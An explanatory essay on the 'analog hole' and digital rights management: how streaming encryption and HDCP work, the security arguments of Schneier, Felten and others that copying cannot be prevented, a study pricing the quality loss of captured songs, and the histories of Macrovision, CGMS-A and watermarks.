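# The analog hole: can anything shown to a user be protected from copying, and does the argument extend to AI models?

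## Digital locks, playback and the meaning of "analog hole"

The analog hole is the possibility of recording a copy-protected film, song or book once a device has turned it into pictures, sound or text that a person can perceive. A publisher can encrypt a film, hide the key and decide which devices may play it, but the customer still has to see the film, and a camera pointed at the screen can record it. The term comes from American disputes over digital television around 2002. It now also refers to the broader argument that no technology can show a work to a customer and also reliably stop that customer from copying it.

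The argument targets digital rights management (DRM), technology that lets a customer use a digital work while limiting copying or other uses. For example, DRM can make a rented film stop playing after 48 hours or allow an e-book to open only in one company's app. DRM is a client-side protection, meaning it has to work on a device the user controls. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives it legal support by forbidding people, with some exceptions, to get around any "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a work under copyright (quoted in U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*, 2024). Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions.

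### One film, from the studio to the screen

Before a customer watches a rented film in a web browser, the streaming service compresses and encrypts it. Encryption scrambles the file using a secret number, called the key, so that it is unreadable to anyone without the key. The service can then distribute the scrambled file freely, as long as it protects the key.

*Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a specification from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), sets out how browsers handle the next steps. The video file carries a short block of data that identifies the keys it needs. The web page passes this block to a content decryption module, the component that unlocks the video on the customer's device. The module generates a licence request, which the page forwards to the service's licence server. If the customer has paid, the server returns a licence that contains the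 key and may attach conditions to its use. The module then decrypts the film piece by piece for as long as the conditions hold. The key becomes unusable when the licence expires. It can also become unusable if there is no "output protection", for instance because the connection to the screen is unencrypted. The W3C also advises services to use separate keys wherever their rules differ, so that a service can, for example, release the low-resolution version to a laptop but withhold the high-resolution one.

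Decryption leaves the film compressed but unencrypted. A decoder then expands it into frames, which are grids of colour values, and a stream of sound samples. Devices vary a good deal in how well they hide this stage. *The encrypted media extension API and watching protected video content*, by the software company Pieces, describes the three levels of Widevine, Google's DRM system. At the lowest level, ordinary software decrypts and processes the video. The middle level decrypts inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off area of the processor that other programs cannot read, but processes the video outside it. The top level does both inside.

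In the last step, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the frames again for the trip over the cable to the television or monitor, which decrypts them. The panel turns the data into light, and the speakers turn it into sound. Rendering is the engineers' term for the whole process of turning stored data into something a person can perceive.

The film is unprotected at several points along this route: at the studio before encryption, in the device's memory after decryption (first compressed, then as full frames), in the display's circuits after HDCP decryption, and in the room as light and sound. DRM can't prevent leaks at the studio, which has to rely on physical security and trusted staff. Engineers can make the film very hard to extract from the memory and circuits by using hardware that resists inspection. They can't do this for the light and sound, because the customer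 has paid to see and hear the film.

### The customer as adversary

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages very well, but it has trouble protecting films because the attacker is the customer. The writer Cory Doctorow illustrated the difference in *DRM talk for HP research* (2005) with a shopper who sends a credit-card number to an online store while an attacker tries to intercept it. Encryption defeats the attacker, who never has the key. It doesn't restrict what the store does with the number afterwards, and nobody expects it to. When a company sends a customer a protected song, there is no third party, and the attacker is, as Doctorow put it, "also the intended recipient of the message".

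A customer cannot play an encrypted song without the key, so the company has to deliver both and rely on the device to decrypt the song without revealing the key to the customer. A stronger cipher is little help, because the protection depends on how well the device hides the key from its owner.

Most owners never look for the secret. In *Testimony of Chris Cookson* (2006), the then chief technology officer of Warner Bros. told the US Senate that the studio expected most consumers to respect copyright when an offer was fair and its limits were clear. The designer still has to treat every owner as a potential adversary, because some will look.

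The studios also need the makers of players and screens to cooperate, which they secure by contract. Richard Parsons of AOL Time Warner, which owned Warner Bros., described the arrangement in *Testimony of Mr. Richard Parsons* (2002). Studios release films scrambled, and a manufacturer gets the keys needed to play them only if it accepts a licence with conditions on how its devices handle the films. Cookson named three such agreements, which together cover much of a film's path through a home: the Content Scramble System (CSS) for DVDs, Digital Transmission Content Protection for home networks, and HDCP for the link to the display. The studios can therefore impose these conditions only on devices that need the keys.

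### Capture and circumvention

In 2002, video could usually be read without a key once it reached the back of the television set. A digital signal carries a picture as numbers, while an analog signal carries it as a continuously varying voltage. Jack Valenti, head of the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, told senators in *If You Cannot Protect What You Own, You Don't Own Anything!* (2002) that at least 95 percent of American homes had analog sets. New high-definition televisions often received analog signals too. *Digital, Analog, and High-Definition TV*, a magazine article, explained that a set-top box would decompress the digital broadcast and then, very likely, send it to the display in analog form. The article predicted that readers would be stunned to learn this.

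Nobody could encrypt the analog connection to the television because, as Cookson pointed out, the standards for such connections were more than 50 years old and existing sets could not decrypt a picture. The box had to send the signal unencrypted. Any device could then receive it without a key, so the device's manufacturer did not have to sign the contract that came with one.

The term originally referred to this situation. The MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002) defines the analog hole as a "gap in content protection architecture". The gap opens when a device turns a protected digital work into an analog signal, which no longer carries the protection, and another device then digitizes that signal into an unprotected file.

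Cookson distinguished the analog hole from circumvention, which means defeating the protection itself. His example of circumvention was DeCSS, a program that undoes the encryption on DVDs. Extracting a decryption key from a player would be another. The DMCA outlaws both circumvention and the tools for it. To use the analog hole, a person runs a cable from the analog output of a DVD player to the input of a DVD recorder, or to a cheap capture card in a computer, and presses play. The player works as its licence requires, and it sends the same signal to a television or a recorder because it cannot detect which one is connected. This kind of copying is capture, which means recording what a system puts out without breaking its protection from inside.

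The distinction is about how the copy is made, and a captured copy can infringe copyright just as a decrypted one can. Cookson had a reason to stress how innocent capture looks, since he was asking Congress for a law to make recording equipment obey the studios' copying rules. At other times, the same fact had helped copyright holders. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, recalled in *General Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2003) that when critics complained that DRM and the ban on circumvention would prevent lawful copying, entertainment companies told courts and the Copyright Office that the analog hole was still there as a safety valve. In 2009 the MPAA recommended that teachers who wanted film clips point a camcorder at a screen instead of decrypting a DVD. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed Cookson's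 proposal, described the hole in 2006 with a similar example, someone making a video montage from a collection of Hitchcock DVDs.

Many captures involve no analog signal. A screenshot copies colour values the computer has already calculated for the display, and a recorder on an unencrypted digital output receives the frames as numbers. People still speak of the analog hole in these cases, with some reason, because the copy is made from the finished picture, after the last digital lock, and the person making it needs no key. The picture's form, whether a voltage, a grid of numbers or light from a panel, affects the quality of the copy but not why the copying is possible. In this wider sense, now the usual one, the analog hole is the possibility of recording a protected work once a device has rendered it.

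The line between capture and circumvention can be fine. Streaming services often make screenshots of a film come out black. A viewer who photographs the screen with a phone is capturing the picture, while one who alters the operating system so that screenshots work again is circumventing a protection, though both get an image of the same frame. A box that strips HDCP's encryption from a cable also circumvents a protection, even though it sits at an output. In a passage that Schoen quotes in *the futility of DRM* (2003), the cryptographer Adam Back grouped two methods together when arguing that encrypted monitors and speakers would not stop copying. Someone could take the digital content from within the output device, or put it through a high-quality conversion to analog and back. The second method is capture, but the first is closer to circumvention if it means opening a monitor and tapping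 the wires after decryption, because the copier has to get inside the protected equipment.

### A hole, or a fact about the world

Valenti was already calling "analog hole" technical jargon in February 2002, so the name must be older than the campaign that spread it. A lawyer for the Home Recording Rights Coalition, which spoke for consumers and electronics companies, said his side had recognised the problem itself since at least 1998, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Squaring Off On 'Analog Hole'*.

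In 2002 the film industry added a demand that the hole be fixed. Valenti listed three goals for Congress: stopping the redistribution of television broadcasts online, plugging the hole, and stopping file-sharing. In April an MPAA report called for every device that converts analog signals into digital ones to include a detector for watermarks, which are hidden marks in a work that devices can detect and act on. Doctorow, then at the EFF, answered in a post that the journalist Declan McCullagh circulated as *Hollywood wants to plug "analog hole," regulate A-D converters* (2002). Doctorow objected that such converters are generic parts found in thermometers, seismographs and mobile phones as well as in camcorders. In June the MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002) confirmed that the plan would need a government mandate covering all such converters.

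Early in 2003 the industries involved set up a joint body, the Analog Reconversion Discussion Group, to look for a compromise. Broadcasting & Cable's *Groups unite to plug analog `reconversion'* reported that its members were tired of the snickers that greeted calls to "plug the analog hole" and had agreed that "reconversion" was a better word. By April, Schoen was telling a cryptography mailing list that what was "previously called the 'analog hole'" was now the "analog reconversion problem". The new term did not last. When Cookson testified in June 2006, the hearing's official title was *The Analog Hole* (2006), and Senator Arlen Specter opened it by describing a "technological loophole".

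Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to the word "hole". In January 2006, a month after two congressmen introduced a bill to regulate video converters, he described "analog hole" as "an artfully chosen term" in Princeton CITP's *The Professional Device Hole*. He wrote that the ease of converting audio and video between digital and analog form is "just a fact about the universe", and that calling it a hole makes it sound like a problem that somebody might solve.

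The complaint is fair to the wide sense of the term but a little unfair to the narrow one. Manufacturers could stop fitting the unprotected socket found on a set-top box in 2002. A draft House bill would have required them to do so by July 2005, as TV Technology's *The Unpluggable Hole* reported, and encrypted digital connections have since replaced the socket for most uses. But changing the socket doesn't affect the light that leaves the screen. The term therefore covers both a connector that the industry could phase out and an output that people need in order to watch anything at all, so two people who disagree about whether the hole can be closed may be using the term in different senses.

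An AI model also has to give its user answers, and the user can copy any one of them as easily as text on a screen. But its developer may want to protect the ability behind the answers, or to control who gets help with what. Does the reasoning about films also apply to those aims?

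## The argument that copying cannot be prevented, premise by premise

In the early 2000s, computer-security specialists argued against copy protection in several short, combative pieces, two of them by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, Schneier (2000) attacked products meant to let the sender of a file control it after it reached someone else's computer, including e-mail that deleted itself on a set date and music that customers could play but not copy. These products all needed software on the recipient's computer that enforced the sender's restrictions. "There's no such thing", Schneier wrote. In *The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention*, Schneier (2001) told the entertainment industry that nobody could make digital files uncopyable, "any more than water can be made not wet".

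Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, followed in October 2001 with *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed*. Edward Felten explained the same conclusion to non-experts on his blog, and Cory Doctorow presented it to Microsoft's researchers in a 2004 talk.

These writers agree that copying cannot be prevented but give three different reasons, sometimes within one paragraph. They argue that anyone can copy bits, that a device that decrypts a work must contain the key, and that people can record whatever a device shows or plays to them. Each claim has a different basis, and something different would defeat each one.

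### Copying the bits

Schneier called the copyability of bits "a natural law of the digital world". This is because a file is a string of ones and zeros, and any string with the same ones and zeros in the same order is the same file. To copy a Rolex, by contrast, a counterfeiter has to build another watch, which is a different object from the original.

The claim is true, but it does DRM little harm on its own, because a copy of a scrambled file is useful only to someone whose player already holds the right key. DVDs are vulnerable because manufacturers load every player with the keys it needs, so a pirate with professional equipment can press an exact duplicate of a disc, still encrypted, and it will play. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003), in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, a technical defence of copy protection, concede that no technology can tell an original disc from a perfect copy.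 Other systems avoid the problem by giving each player its own key. Godwin, in *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, points out that a customer there who obtained someone else's file and the matching key still couldn't play the film on their own player.

Because bits can be copied, a seller who wants to prevent copying has to supply something that isn't just bits, or hold some of the bits back. Software companies tried both in the 1980s, according to the security engineer Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020). Some sold programs that ran only with a master floppy disk, which the company had formatted in an unusual way or burned holes in with a laser.

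Sony did something similar with PlayStation games, which came on standard compact discs. Wallach describes how the company put deliberately wrong checksums, the numbers a drive uses to detect errors, on some tracks. Ordinary CD burners wouldn't write wrong checksums, and the console wouldn't play a disc without them. Owners responded by soldering in a cheap chip that sent the console the bad data it checked for, whatever disc was in the drive. The discs were still hard to copy exactly, but an altered console could play inexact copies.

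### The key inside the player

The PlayStation chip worked because the owner controlled the machine, and the claim about keys depends on the same fact. Schneier wrote that "the display device must contain the decryption key in order to work", and called this the Achilles' heel of protection by encryption. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Doctorow made the same point about DVDs and estimated that people broke DRM systems within minutes or days, and rarely took months.

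In Princeton CITP's *Why Unbreakable Codes Don't Make Unbreakable DRM*, Felten explained that DRM is insecure even though unbreakable codes exist. He had found that when experts called DRM insecure, people often took them to mean that any code can be broken. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that one code, the one-time pad, cannot be. Felten compared a good code to an impregnable armoured truck that carries a shop's takings to the bank. Nobody can rob the truck while its doors are shut, but someone has to open them at the shop to load the money and at the bank to unload it. With DRM, he wrote, it is as if a criminal controlled the bank.

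A player can contain a key that its owner is unable to read. The argument works only if the owner also has enough control over the player to extract the key, or the film once the player has decrypted it. Schneier supplied this step in 2000 with a character named Jane Hacker, who can run a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it), work out how the protection operates and disable it. The manufacturer can only make her task harder. She may not even need the key. By Schneier's account, the people who broke DVD protection targeted the video stream after the software player had decrypted it.

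He cited several cases as evidence for Jane's success. Designers of online games such as Quake kept trying to block bots, programs that helped players react faster than a human can, but hackers got past every measure. Unprotected copies of Stephen King's e-book *Riding the Bullet* appeared two days after its release in 2000.

A seller can defeat Jane by taking the device out of her control. Some game companies did this by holding tournament finals at trade shows, on their own computers. Software companies can put a critical part of a program on a server, or in a dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer. Someone with a debugger then has no complete program to copy. Anderson thinks this is the only approach that lasts, and that otherwise "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually". Since the early 2010s much of the industry has sold software as an online subscription,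 and he considers its copying problem solved. A film studio can't fully do the same. A program can do its work on a server and send back only the results, but the studio has to send the whole picture, because the customer is paying for the picture.

### What perfect hardware would change

The studio's other option is a device that the customer owns but can't get inside. Schneier discussed a plan to move decryption from the computer to the monitor and speakers, where no program on the computer could reach the film. He thought this would make the protection "harder, not impossible" to break. In the earlier essay, he had guessed that secure hardware might delay professionals by a few years. Felten said only that DRM was insecure "at least based on today's state of the art". These are informed opinions about engineering, and they don't rule out a better device.

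In the comments under Princeton CITP's *DRM Wars*, a 2006 post by Felten, one commenter wrote that people can "always" reverse-engineer the software on a customer's machine. Bruce Boyden, a lawyer who had represented entertainment companies, thought "always" was too strong and asked who had shown this. He added that media formats change every couple of decades, so a scheme only needed to hold for 10 or 20 years.

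Felten replied that in security the burden of proof falls on whoever claims a system is secure. Another reply defended the word "always" for general-purpose computers, whose owners can read any program as a string of bits, but acknowledged that someone could conceivably build a closed player whose software nobody could reach. A reading list posted in the thread included work by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who proved that no method can disguise every program so well that its code reveals no more than its outputs do.

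Suppose a manufacturer builds a perfect player: a television that decrypts films inside a sealed panel and destroys its keys if anyone tries to open it. The device still contains the key, as Schneier said it must, but that doesn't help a copier, because the owner can't extract the key or the decrypted file. However, the film still leaves the panel as light, and a camera can receive the same light as the viewer's eyes. The manufacturer has only moved the point where protection ends from inside the player to the front of the screen. In Felten's comparison, that point is the bank, where the truck has to be opened.

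The claim about recording therefore holds even if the hardware is perfect, because it depends on physics and not on the owner's skill with electronics. To prevent recording, a company would have to show a picture that people could see but cameras couldn't record, or control the cameras. Even defenders of copy protection accept the claim. Kocher and colleagues, who designed such systems for a living, wrote that "No technology can eliminate recording from analog or unprotected outputs".

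*Digital Signets*, a cryptography paper by Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor, states that without tamper-proof hardware the problem of illegal redistribution "has no cryptographically secure solution", because a legitimate user has access to the material and can capture it. The paper applies this to software, video, documents and music alike. The exception for hardware makes sense for software, which can run inside a sealed box while the user sees only the results. It doesn't work for video, because the owner of a sealed television can still record the picture, even if the keys stay secret.

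Sealed hardware would still affect the quality of copies. Someone who gets the key or the decrypted file has exactly what the studio sent, while filming the screen yields only a recording. If hardware became good enough to protect the key and the file, the case against copy protection would depend on how good such recordings are.

### The argument in full

The argument that doesn't depend on weak hardware has four premises:

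1. The seller must deliver the work in a form that the customer can perceive.
2. Whatever people can perceive, someone can record.
3. The recording is a good enough substitute for the original.
4. One copy is enough to supply everyone who wants one.

Therefore, protection on the customer's device cannot prevent copying.

The argument doesn't depend on the claim about keys, so that claim isn't on this list. When keys do leak, copiers get a perfect copy, which easily satisfies premise 3. The fact that bits can be copied matters mainly to premise 4, because a recording stored as a file can be duplicated almost for free.

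Premises 1 and 2 establish only that someone can make some copy, not how good it will be, who can make it or who else will get it. Doctorow told the Microsoft researchers about a mother of three who bought *Toy Story* on DVD and tried to tape it, so that her children could wear out the tape instead of the disc. She connected the DVD player to the video recorder correctly, but Macrovision, a system that disrupts the signal a recorder receives, made the tape useless. A gadget costing about $10 would have let her make a usable copy, but she didn't know about it. She could also have pointed a camcorder at the television, but the copy would have been poor.

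Doctorow expected her to download the next film from a file-sharing network, which relies on premise 4. He used the same premise when he imagined his audience objecting that Microsoft's planned secure hardware would seal the secrets onto the circuit board with epoxy. He referred them to the "Darknet" paper, in which four Microsoft engineers had described how people share copied works, rather than arguing that somebody would get through the epoxy. Users don't need to break the protection themselves if a search engine can find a copy that someone else has already unlocked. That is a good answer to the hardware objection, but only if one copy is enough.

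Schneier supported premise 4 slightly differently, arguing that an expert can package a break as a program that anyone can then download and run. A perfectly sealed player would leave no break to package, but people could still share recordings.

Premise 3 hasn't always been true, and some of the best evidence comes from Wallach, who thought copy protection was doomed. He recalled that analog recordings lost quality with each generation of copying, so people who wanted the best sound bought their own. When compact discs arrived, duplicating one required expensive equipment, and a tape copy lacked conveniences such as instant track skipping. Copying was possible throughout those years, and Wallach thought ordinary copyright law dealt with it well enough.

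Schneier's business advice also relies on products for which premise 3 is false. He suggested selling things that a copy can't replace, such as real-time share prices that others get only after a delay, or a printed book that is pleasant to carry. The Grateful Dead could afford to let fans tape their concerts and share the tapes because the band made its money from the performances, and a tape doesn't replace a night at a concert. The argument applies most strongly to products like recorded songs, where nearly all the value is in what the customer hears.

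The word "prevent" in the conclusion can also mean either stopping every copy or keeping copying rare enough for sales to continue, which may be all a studio wants. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that protection fails in the first sense, but the argument needs all four premises for the second.

### Comparisons with the laws of physics

Wallach wrote that copying bits will always be easy, a fact "seemingly as axiomatic as the speed of light or the conservation of energy". He added that systems meant to restrict copying had always failed, and that he saw no reason for that to change. Most of his article is historical evidence of such failures. The evidence is good, but past failures don't establish a limit on what any engineer could ever do, as the speed of light does.

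The list was also fairly short. Boyden pointed out in 2006 that DRM on mass-market media had existed for only about a decade, and that most works then in circulation had been released either unprotected or under CSS, the DVD system. CSS was a poor test of what was possible. According to Kocher and colleagues, its designers had too little security experience and used their own secret encryption method, which proved trivial to break, but CSS would probably have failed even with better cryptography.

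A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, instead compared unbreakable DRM to perpetual motion and said that anyone who claims to have it is "either clueless or lying". Physicists can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without finding its flaw, because the conservation of energy rules out every design. A claim to have made a film that viewers can see but nobody can record can be dismissed in the same way. But the post was commenting on a passage in which Doctorow said that someone can always extract the key from a DVD player. No law of physics guarantees that, so an expert has to examine each player. Unlike a perpetual-motion machine, a lock also doesn't have to last forever to succeed, and a studio would be delighted with one that lasted ten years.

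Schneier listed three natural laws of the digital world: bits can be copied, software can package skill, and there are no political boundaries. By the third he meant that the DMCA doesn't bind other countries. That is a fact about legislation, and he acknowledged that many countries could pass similar laws, though he doubted that they would ever cover the whole world. Later in the essay he also called "unrestricted distribution" a natural law. This goes too far, because whether people distribute copies depends on the price of the original, the risk of being caught and the trouble involved.

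His comparison with water has a similar limit, because people can keep water in a bottle even though they can't make it dry. Encryption does something comparable for a film. People can still copy the bits, but the copies are useless until someone decrypts them. The weak point is that the customer has to decrypt the film to watch it.

### Imperfect locks

Kocher and colleagues, of the security firm Cryptography Research, quoted Schneier's prediction that all copy protection would be broken and largely agreed with it. They had "little optimism" that any complete system would survive for the life of a successful format. But they denied that this made copy protection pointless. Credit cards relied on insecure magnetic stripes, yet card companies held fraud below 0.1 percent of transaction volume by detecting it and responding. Software companies managed viruses similarly, with regular updates.

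A similar proposal for films would give each disc its own security program, which the player would run before decrypting anything. If pirates broke a particular model of player, the publisher could program its next discs not to play on that model, or to play only at lower quality. Hidden marks in the picture would show which player had produced a pirated copy, even one recorded from a screen. The firm behind the proposal had a commercial interest in it, with patents pending, but acknowledged that older films would remain exposed and that no player could stop people from sharing a copy once its protection was gone.

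The best reply to the argument does not dispute its first two premises. Kocher and colleagues accept that someone will always be able to make a copy, but they reject the conclusion that protection is therefore useless, because a publisher can still profit from making piracy slower, riskier and more expensive.

Their comparison with credit cards has a weakness. A thief can use a stolen card number only until the bank cancels that one account, but a pirate can give an unlocked film to everyone, and the studio can't cancel it. Felten made the same objection when Boyden compared DRM to the lock on a house. Felten wrote that every burglar has to pick a house lock himself, but with DRM one person picks it "and the door swings open for everybody".

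Boyden answered that people who buy stolen goods don't pick locks either, and that one burglar can supply a pawnshop. He argued that locks and burglary laws are still useful because they push stolen goods onto a black market that most customers avoid, which leaves room for honest shops. He admitted that the effect might fade if ordinary people stopped seeing anything wrong with that market. Felten wasn't persuaded, since every worthwhile song, film and television programme was already on the file-sharing networks. They disagreed about premise 4, specifically whether everyone will use a copy that is available to everyone.

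The MPAA, the film industry's trade group, made an argument similar to Boyden's when it defended a proposed anti-copying marker for television broadcasts. In a passage quoted in SCL's *Keep Looking*, it said that "Most people are honest" and wouldn't try to get around the marker. Felten replied that honest people stay honest without any help, just as tall people stay tall.

People's honesty depends partly on their circumstances, so even copy protection that is easy to defeat can reduce copying. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control software stopped every few months and displayed a fake fault message with instructions to phone for help. Staff then checked the customer's licence and gave out a password. A customer who understood the trick could easily have defeated it, but the message usually reached a junior clerk, who made the call. Other companies displayed the buyer's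 name on the screen, which didn't stop determined pirates but made people less willing to give copies to colleagues. Schneier also wrote that copy protection "keeps the honest honest", and that this is sometimes good enough.

Most sellers of mass-market software had given up on technical protection by the 1990s. Anderson lists several reasons. Hobbyists competed to publish unlocked versions, and the locks got in the way of paying customers who wanted to make backups. Some people who tried a pirated program later bought it, as Anderson did after borrowing a friend's copy of Turbo Pascal, a $49.95 programming tool.

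## How good captured copies are, and the attempts to stop recording

The argument's third premise, that a recording is a good enough substitute for the original, depends on how much quality the recording loses and how much buyers mind. For decades, film and music companies tried to degrade recordings or prevent machines from making them, with mixed results.

### One lossy step

A recorder stores a continuous signal as numbers by sampling it, or measuring its strength at regular intervals. A compact disc holds 44,100 measurements per second for each stereo channel. By the sampling theorem, the measurements fully determine a signal if their rate is more than twice its highest frequency. A CD can therefore hold sounds up to about 22,000 cycles per second, slightly beyond the range of human hearing. The recorder also rounds each measurement to one of 65,536 levels. The rounding error is about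 98 decibels weaker than the loudest tone, so it is too faint to matter in normal listening.

Sampling therefore degrades the copy very little. Most of the damage comes from noise, the random disturbance that cables, amplifiers, microphones and rooms add before the recorder measures the signal. Engineers describe it with the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of signal power to noise power. At 60 dB, the signal is a million times as powerful as the noise.

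Suppose someone copies a tape, then copies the copy, and so on, and each pass adds the same amount of noise, 60 dB below the signal. An analog recorder can't separate the old noise from the music, so it copies both. After ten passes the noise power is ten times what one pass adds, while the signal is unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio has fallen to 60 − 10 log₁₀(10) = 50 dB. After a hundred passes it is 40 dB. Real tapes do worse, because each pass also weakens the high frequencies.

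Now suppose that only the first pass is analog and that a computer stores the result as a file. The file starts at 60 dB, like the first tape. To copy it, a device only has to determine whether each bit is a one or a zero. A disturbance too small to turn one into the other leaves no trace in the next copy, and error-correcting codes repair most of the larger ones. The millionth copy is still at 60 dB. (This is true of copying the file. Someone who compresses it again, for instance to make it smaller, usually loses a little more each time.)

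The tapes that Dan Wallach remembered, which got worse with every generation, belong to the first case. *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'*, a Next TV trade article on the dispute, overstated the quality of captured copies when it said that pirates could use analog connections to make "a perfect digital copy". The initial recording is imperfect, although pirates can then copy it without further loss. But only one person has to make that recording, and they can take great care over it.

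The loss in the first step varies widely. A screenshot adds no noise. A camera pointed at a television picks up reflections, and its pixel grid can interfere with the screen's to produce rippling patterns. A careful person can avoid most of this with a tripod and a dark room. According to EFF, the film studios admitted that filming a television with a camcorder could produce high-quality copies.

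### A loss worth 24 cents

Sicker, Ohm and Gunaji tested how hard it was to capture songs and how much worse the copies sounded to listeners (*The Analog Hole and the Price of Music*, 2007). Paul Ohm, a law professor, described the work in two blog posts, beginning with *The Price of Music and the Analog Hole (1 of 2)* (2007).

The researchers captured songs in two ways. They ran a cable from one computer's "line out" socket to another's "line in" socket, and they placed one computer's speakers next to another's microphones, which required expensive, high-end equipment. Both methods took some time and required software that hadn't come with the computers, but little technical knowledge.

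Seventy people then completed an online listening test. Each song came in three versions: the digital original, the cable copy and the microphone copy. Every listener compared the quality of the versions in all nine ordered pairs, including each version against itself. They picked the original about 51 percent more often than the cable copy and about 42 percent more often than the microphone copy. If they had to choose one version each time, that is a split of roughly 60 to 40 in both cases. Listeners could hear a difference but were far from unanimous about which version was better.

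The microphone copies did slightly better than the cable copies, which is odd because sending music through the air of a room should degrade it more than sending it down a wire. The difference is small and may be due to chance.

To put a price on the loss of quality, the researchers attached random hypothetical prices to the songs. A listener might have to choose between version A at 55 cents and version B at 25 cents. Using choices across many pairs and prices, they estimated with a statistical model that an analog copy had to be 24 cents cheaper to make up for its worse sound. A listener who would pay 99 cents for the original, then the standard price of a song online, would on average pay 75 cents for an analog copy.

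In a separate survey, the researchers questioned 90 people who said that most of their digital music came from illegal file sharing and that they hadn't bought any from an online store in the previous six months. Twenty percent would pay nothing for a song, and the other 80 percent would pay between 20 and 40 cents for a legal download. Those willing to pay wanted to own legal music, find songs more easily, and be able to count on the quality. Eighty percent also said they would want to be able to move any music they bought between players.

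Both surveys were small, and nobody in them spent any money. Ohm gives the price difference as 23.9828 cents, but with 70 listeners even 24 cents is a rough estimate. People taking an online test listen on whatever speakers or headphones they have, and good ones would probably have made the differences more obvious. The experiment also tested only two set-ups. Ohm points out that a tape recorder aimed out of the window at a neighbour's stereo would do much worse, and that professional equipment costing thousands of dollars would make a copy nearly as good as the original. The experiment didn't cover films, for which the losses may be larger.

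Even so, the result supports the third premise for songs. A pirated copy is free, so a loss in sound quality worth 24 cents can't offset a price difference of 99 cents. On these figures, sound quality alone gave people little reason to buy, and sellers had to rely more on the other things the file-sharers mentioned, legality and convenience.

### A signal that only recorders misread

The earliest way to make captures worse exploited a difference between televisions and video recorders. Copyguard used this method in 1975, but it made the picture unstable on some televisions even with purchased tapes. Macrovision replaced it in the 1980s and ruined the *Toy Story* tape in Cory Doctorow's story.

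Macrovision disrupts video recording by adding pulses of excessive voltage to an analog signal's vertical blanking intervals, the short gaps between frames that carry no picture. A video recorder has an automatic gain control, a circuit that measures the strength of the incoming signal and adjusts it to suit the tape. The pulses make this circuit respond as if the whole signal were too strong, and the recorded picture swings between dark and bright. Most televisions don't react to the pulses, so the film looks normal when watched directly. A later version also disturbed the part of the signal that sets the colours, which left coloured bands across the recording.

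Macrovision's signal works only on recorders that have a particular weakness. Manufacturers could have designed recorders without it, so the US Congress passed a copyright law in 1998 that required new analog video cassette recorders to respond to the signal. According to the U.S. Code (2012), a recorder complies if it detects the protection and refuses to record, or if its recording shows "a meaningfully distorted or degraded display" when played.

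Removing the pulses was easy. A hobbyist could build a box, known as a video stabiliser, that detected the gaps between frames and set them to black. Seth Schoen of the EFF, writing to the industry group that was looking for a way to close the hole, noted that Macrovision's own patents described several ways to remove its distortions. In 2005 Macrovision sued Sima Products, whose video processors removed the pulses, and won an injunction against their sale before the two sides settled.

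Macrovision could also interfere with lawful copying. Many DVD recorders misidentified the unsteady signal from a worn tape as copy protection and blocked people from copying their home movies. Cable television made little use of the system, although its programmers were complaining most loudly about the analog hole. Bill Wall of the set-top box maker Scientific Atlanta told Next TV that his company's boxes supported Macrovision but that, as far as he knew, nobody had bought the licence needed to turn it on.

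Macrovision shows that a signal can look fine to a viewer and still record badly. This is a narrow exception to the idea that someone can record whatever people can perceive, because it depended on a particular circuit in one kind of machine and didn't affect the light from the screen.

### Marks that recorders have to obey

A different approach leaves the signal intact and attaches an instruction to it. CGMS-A (Copy Generation Management System for Analog), the system the film industry favoured for analog video, stores a few bits in the gap between frames. These bits indicate whether a recorder may copy the programme freely, once or not at all. An additional bit can indicate that the owner doesn't want the programme sent outside the home.

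HBO, a premium television network, backed CGMS-A. HBO's technology chief, Bob Zitter, said the clips of *The Sopranos* on YouTube all came from analog outputs, and that HBO couldn't offer new services, such as letting customers burn programmes to DVD, until somebody began to close the hole. Sony, Toshiba, Philips and Motorola had built CGMS-A into their products, but other manufacturers hadn't. Wall, whose boxes also sent the flags, thought the flags would only keep "honest people honest".

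The flags are also easy to lose. In Princeton CITP's *CGMS-A + VEIL = SDMI ?*, Edward Felten pointed out that digital video has no gaps between frames, so a simple conversion to digital drops the flags stored there. The format is public, so anyone who wants to remove the flags deliberately can find them. The companies that proposed CGMS-A to the industry group acknowledged that blanking the lines that carry them was "not difficult" with cheap equipment.

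Schoen worried about deaf viewers, because closed captions travel in the same gap. Until then, nobody had a reason to strip out that part of the signal. If it also carried copying restrictions, people would start buying devices that erased it, along with the captions. He compared the plan to a general protecting a military post by placing it beside a hospital, which endangers the hospital.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture or sound itself. The designer has to make changes that people don't notice but that survive ordinary processing, including compression, which works largely by discarding what people don't notice. The music industry tried this first, in the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI). Its scheme paired a robust watermark with a second signal. If a player found the watermark without the second signal, it was to treat the song as tampered with and apply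 strict limits.

SDMI chose four candidate watermarks and published some information about them. Researchers including Felten soon found ways to remove all four, and he wrote that an attacker needed only modest skill. Schoen reported that very simple methods, such as slightly distorting the picture or changing the playback speed, had defeated dozens of other watermarks. He wrote that most of the proposed video watermarks were secret and had not passed the kind of public test that the US government used to choose its standard encryption method, AES. Competitors in that selection had to publish their designs, and experts around the world then spent years trying to break them.

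A perfect, unremovable watermark would still have had a problem. A watermark doesn't stop a recording. A detector inside the recorder has to find it, and the recorder then has to stop. If a recorder has no detector, it copies the film and the watermark together, and the mark has no effect. (A mark that differs for each customer, so that a studio can trace a leak, doesn't need the recorder's cooperation.)

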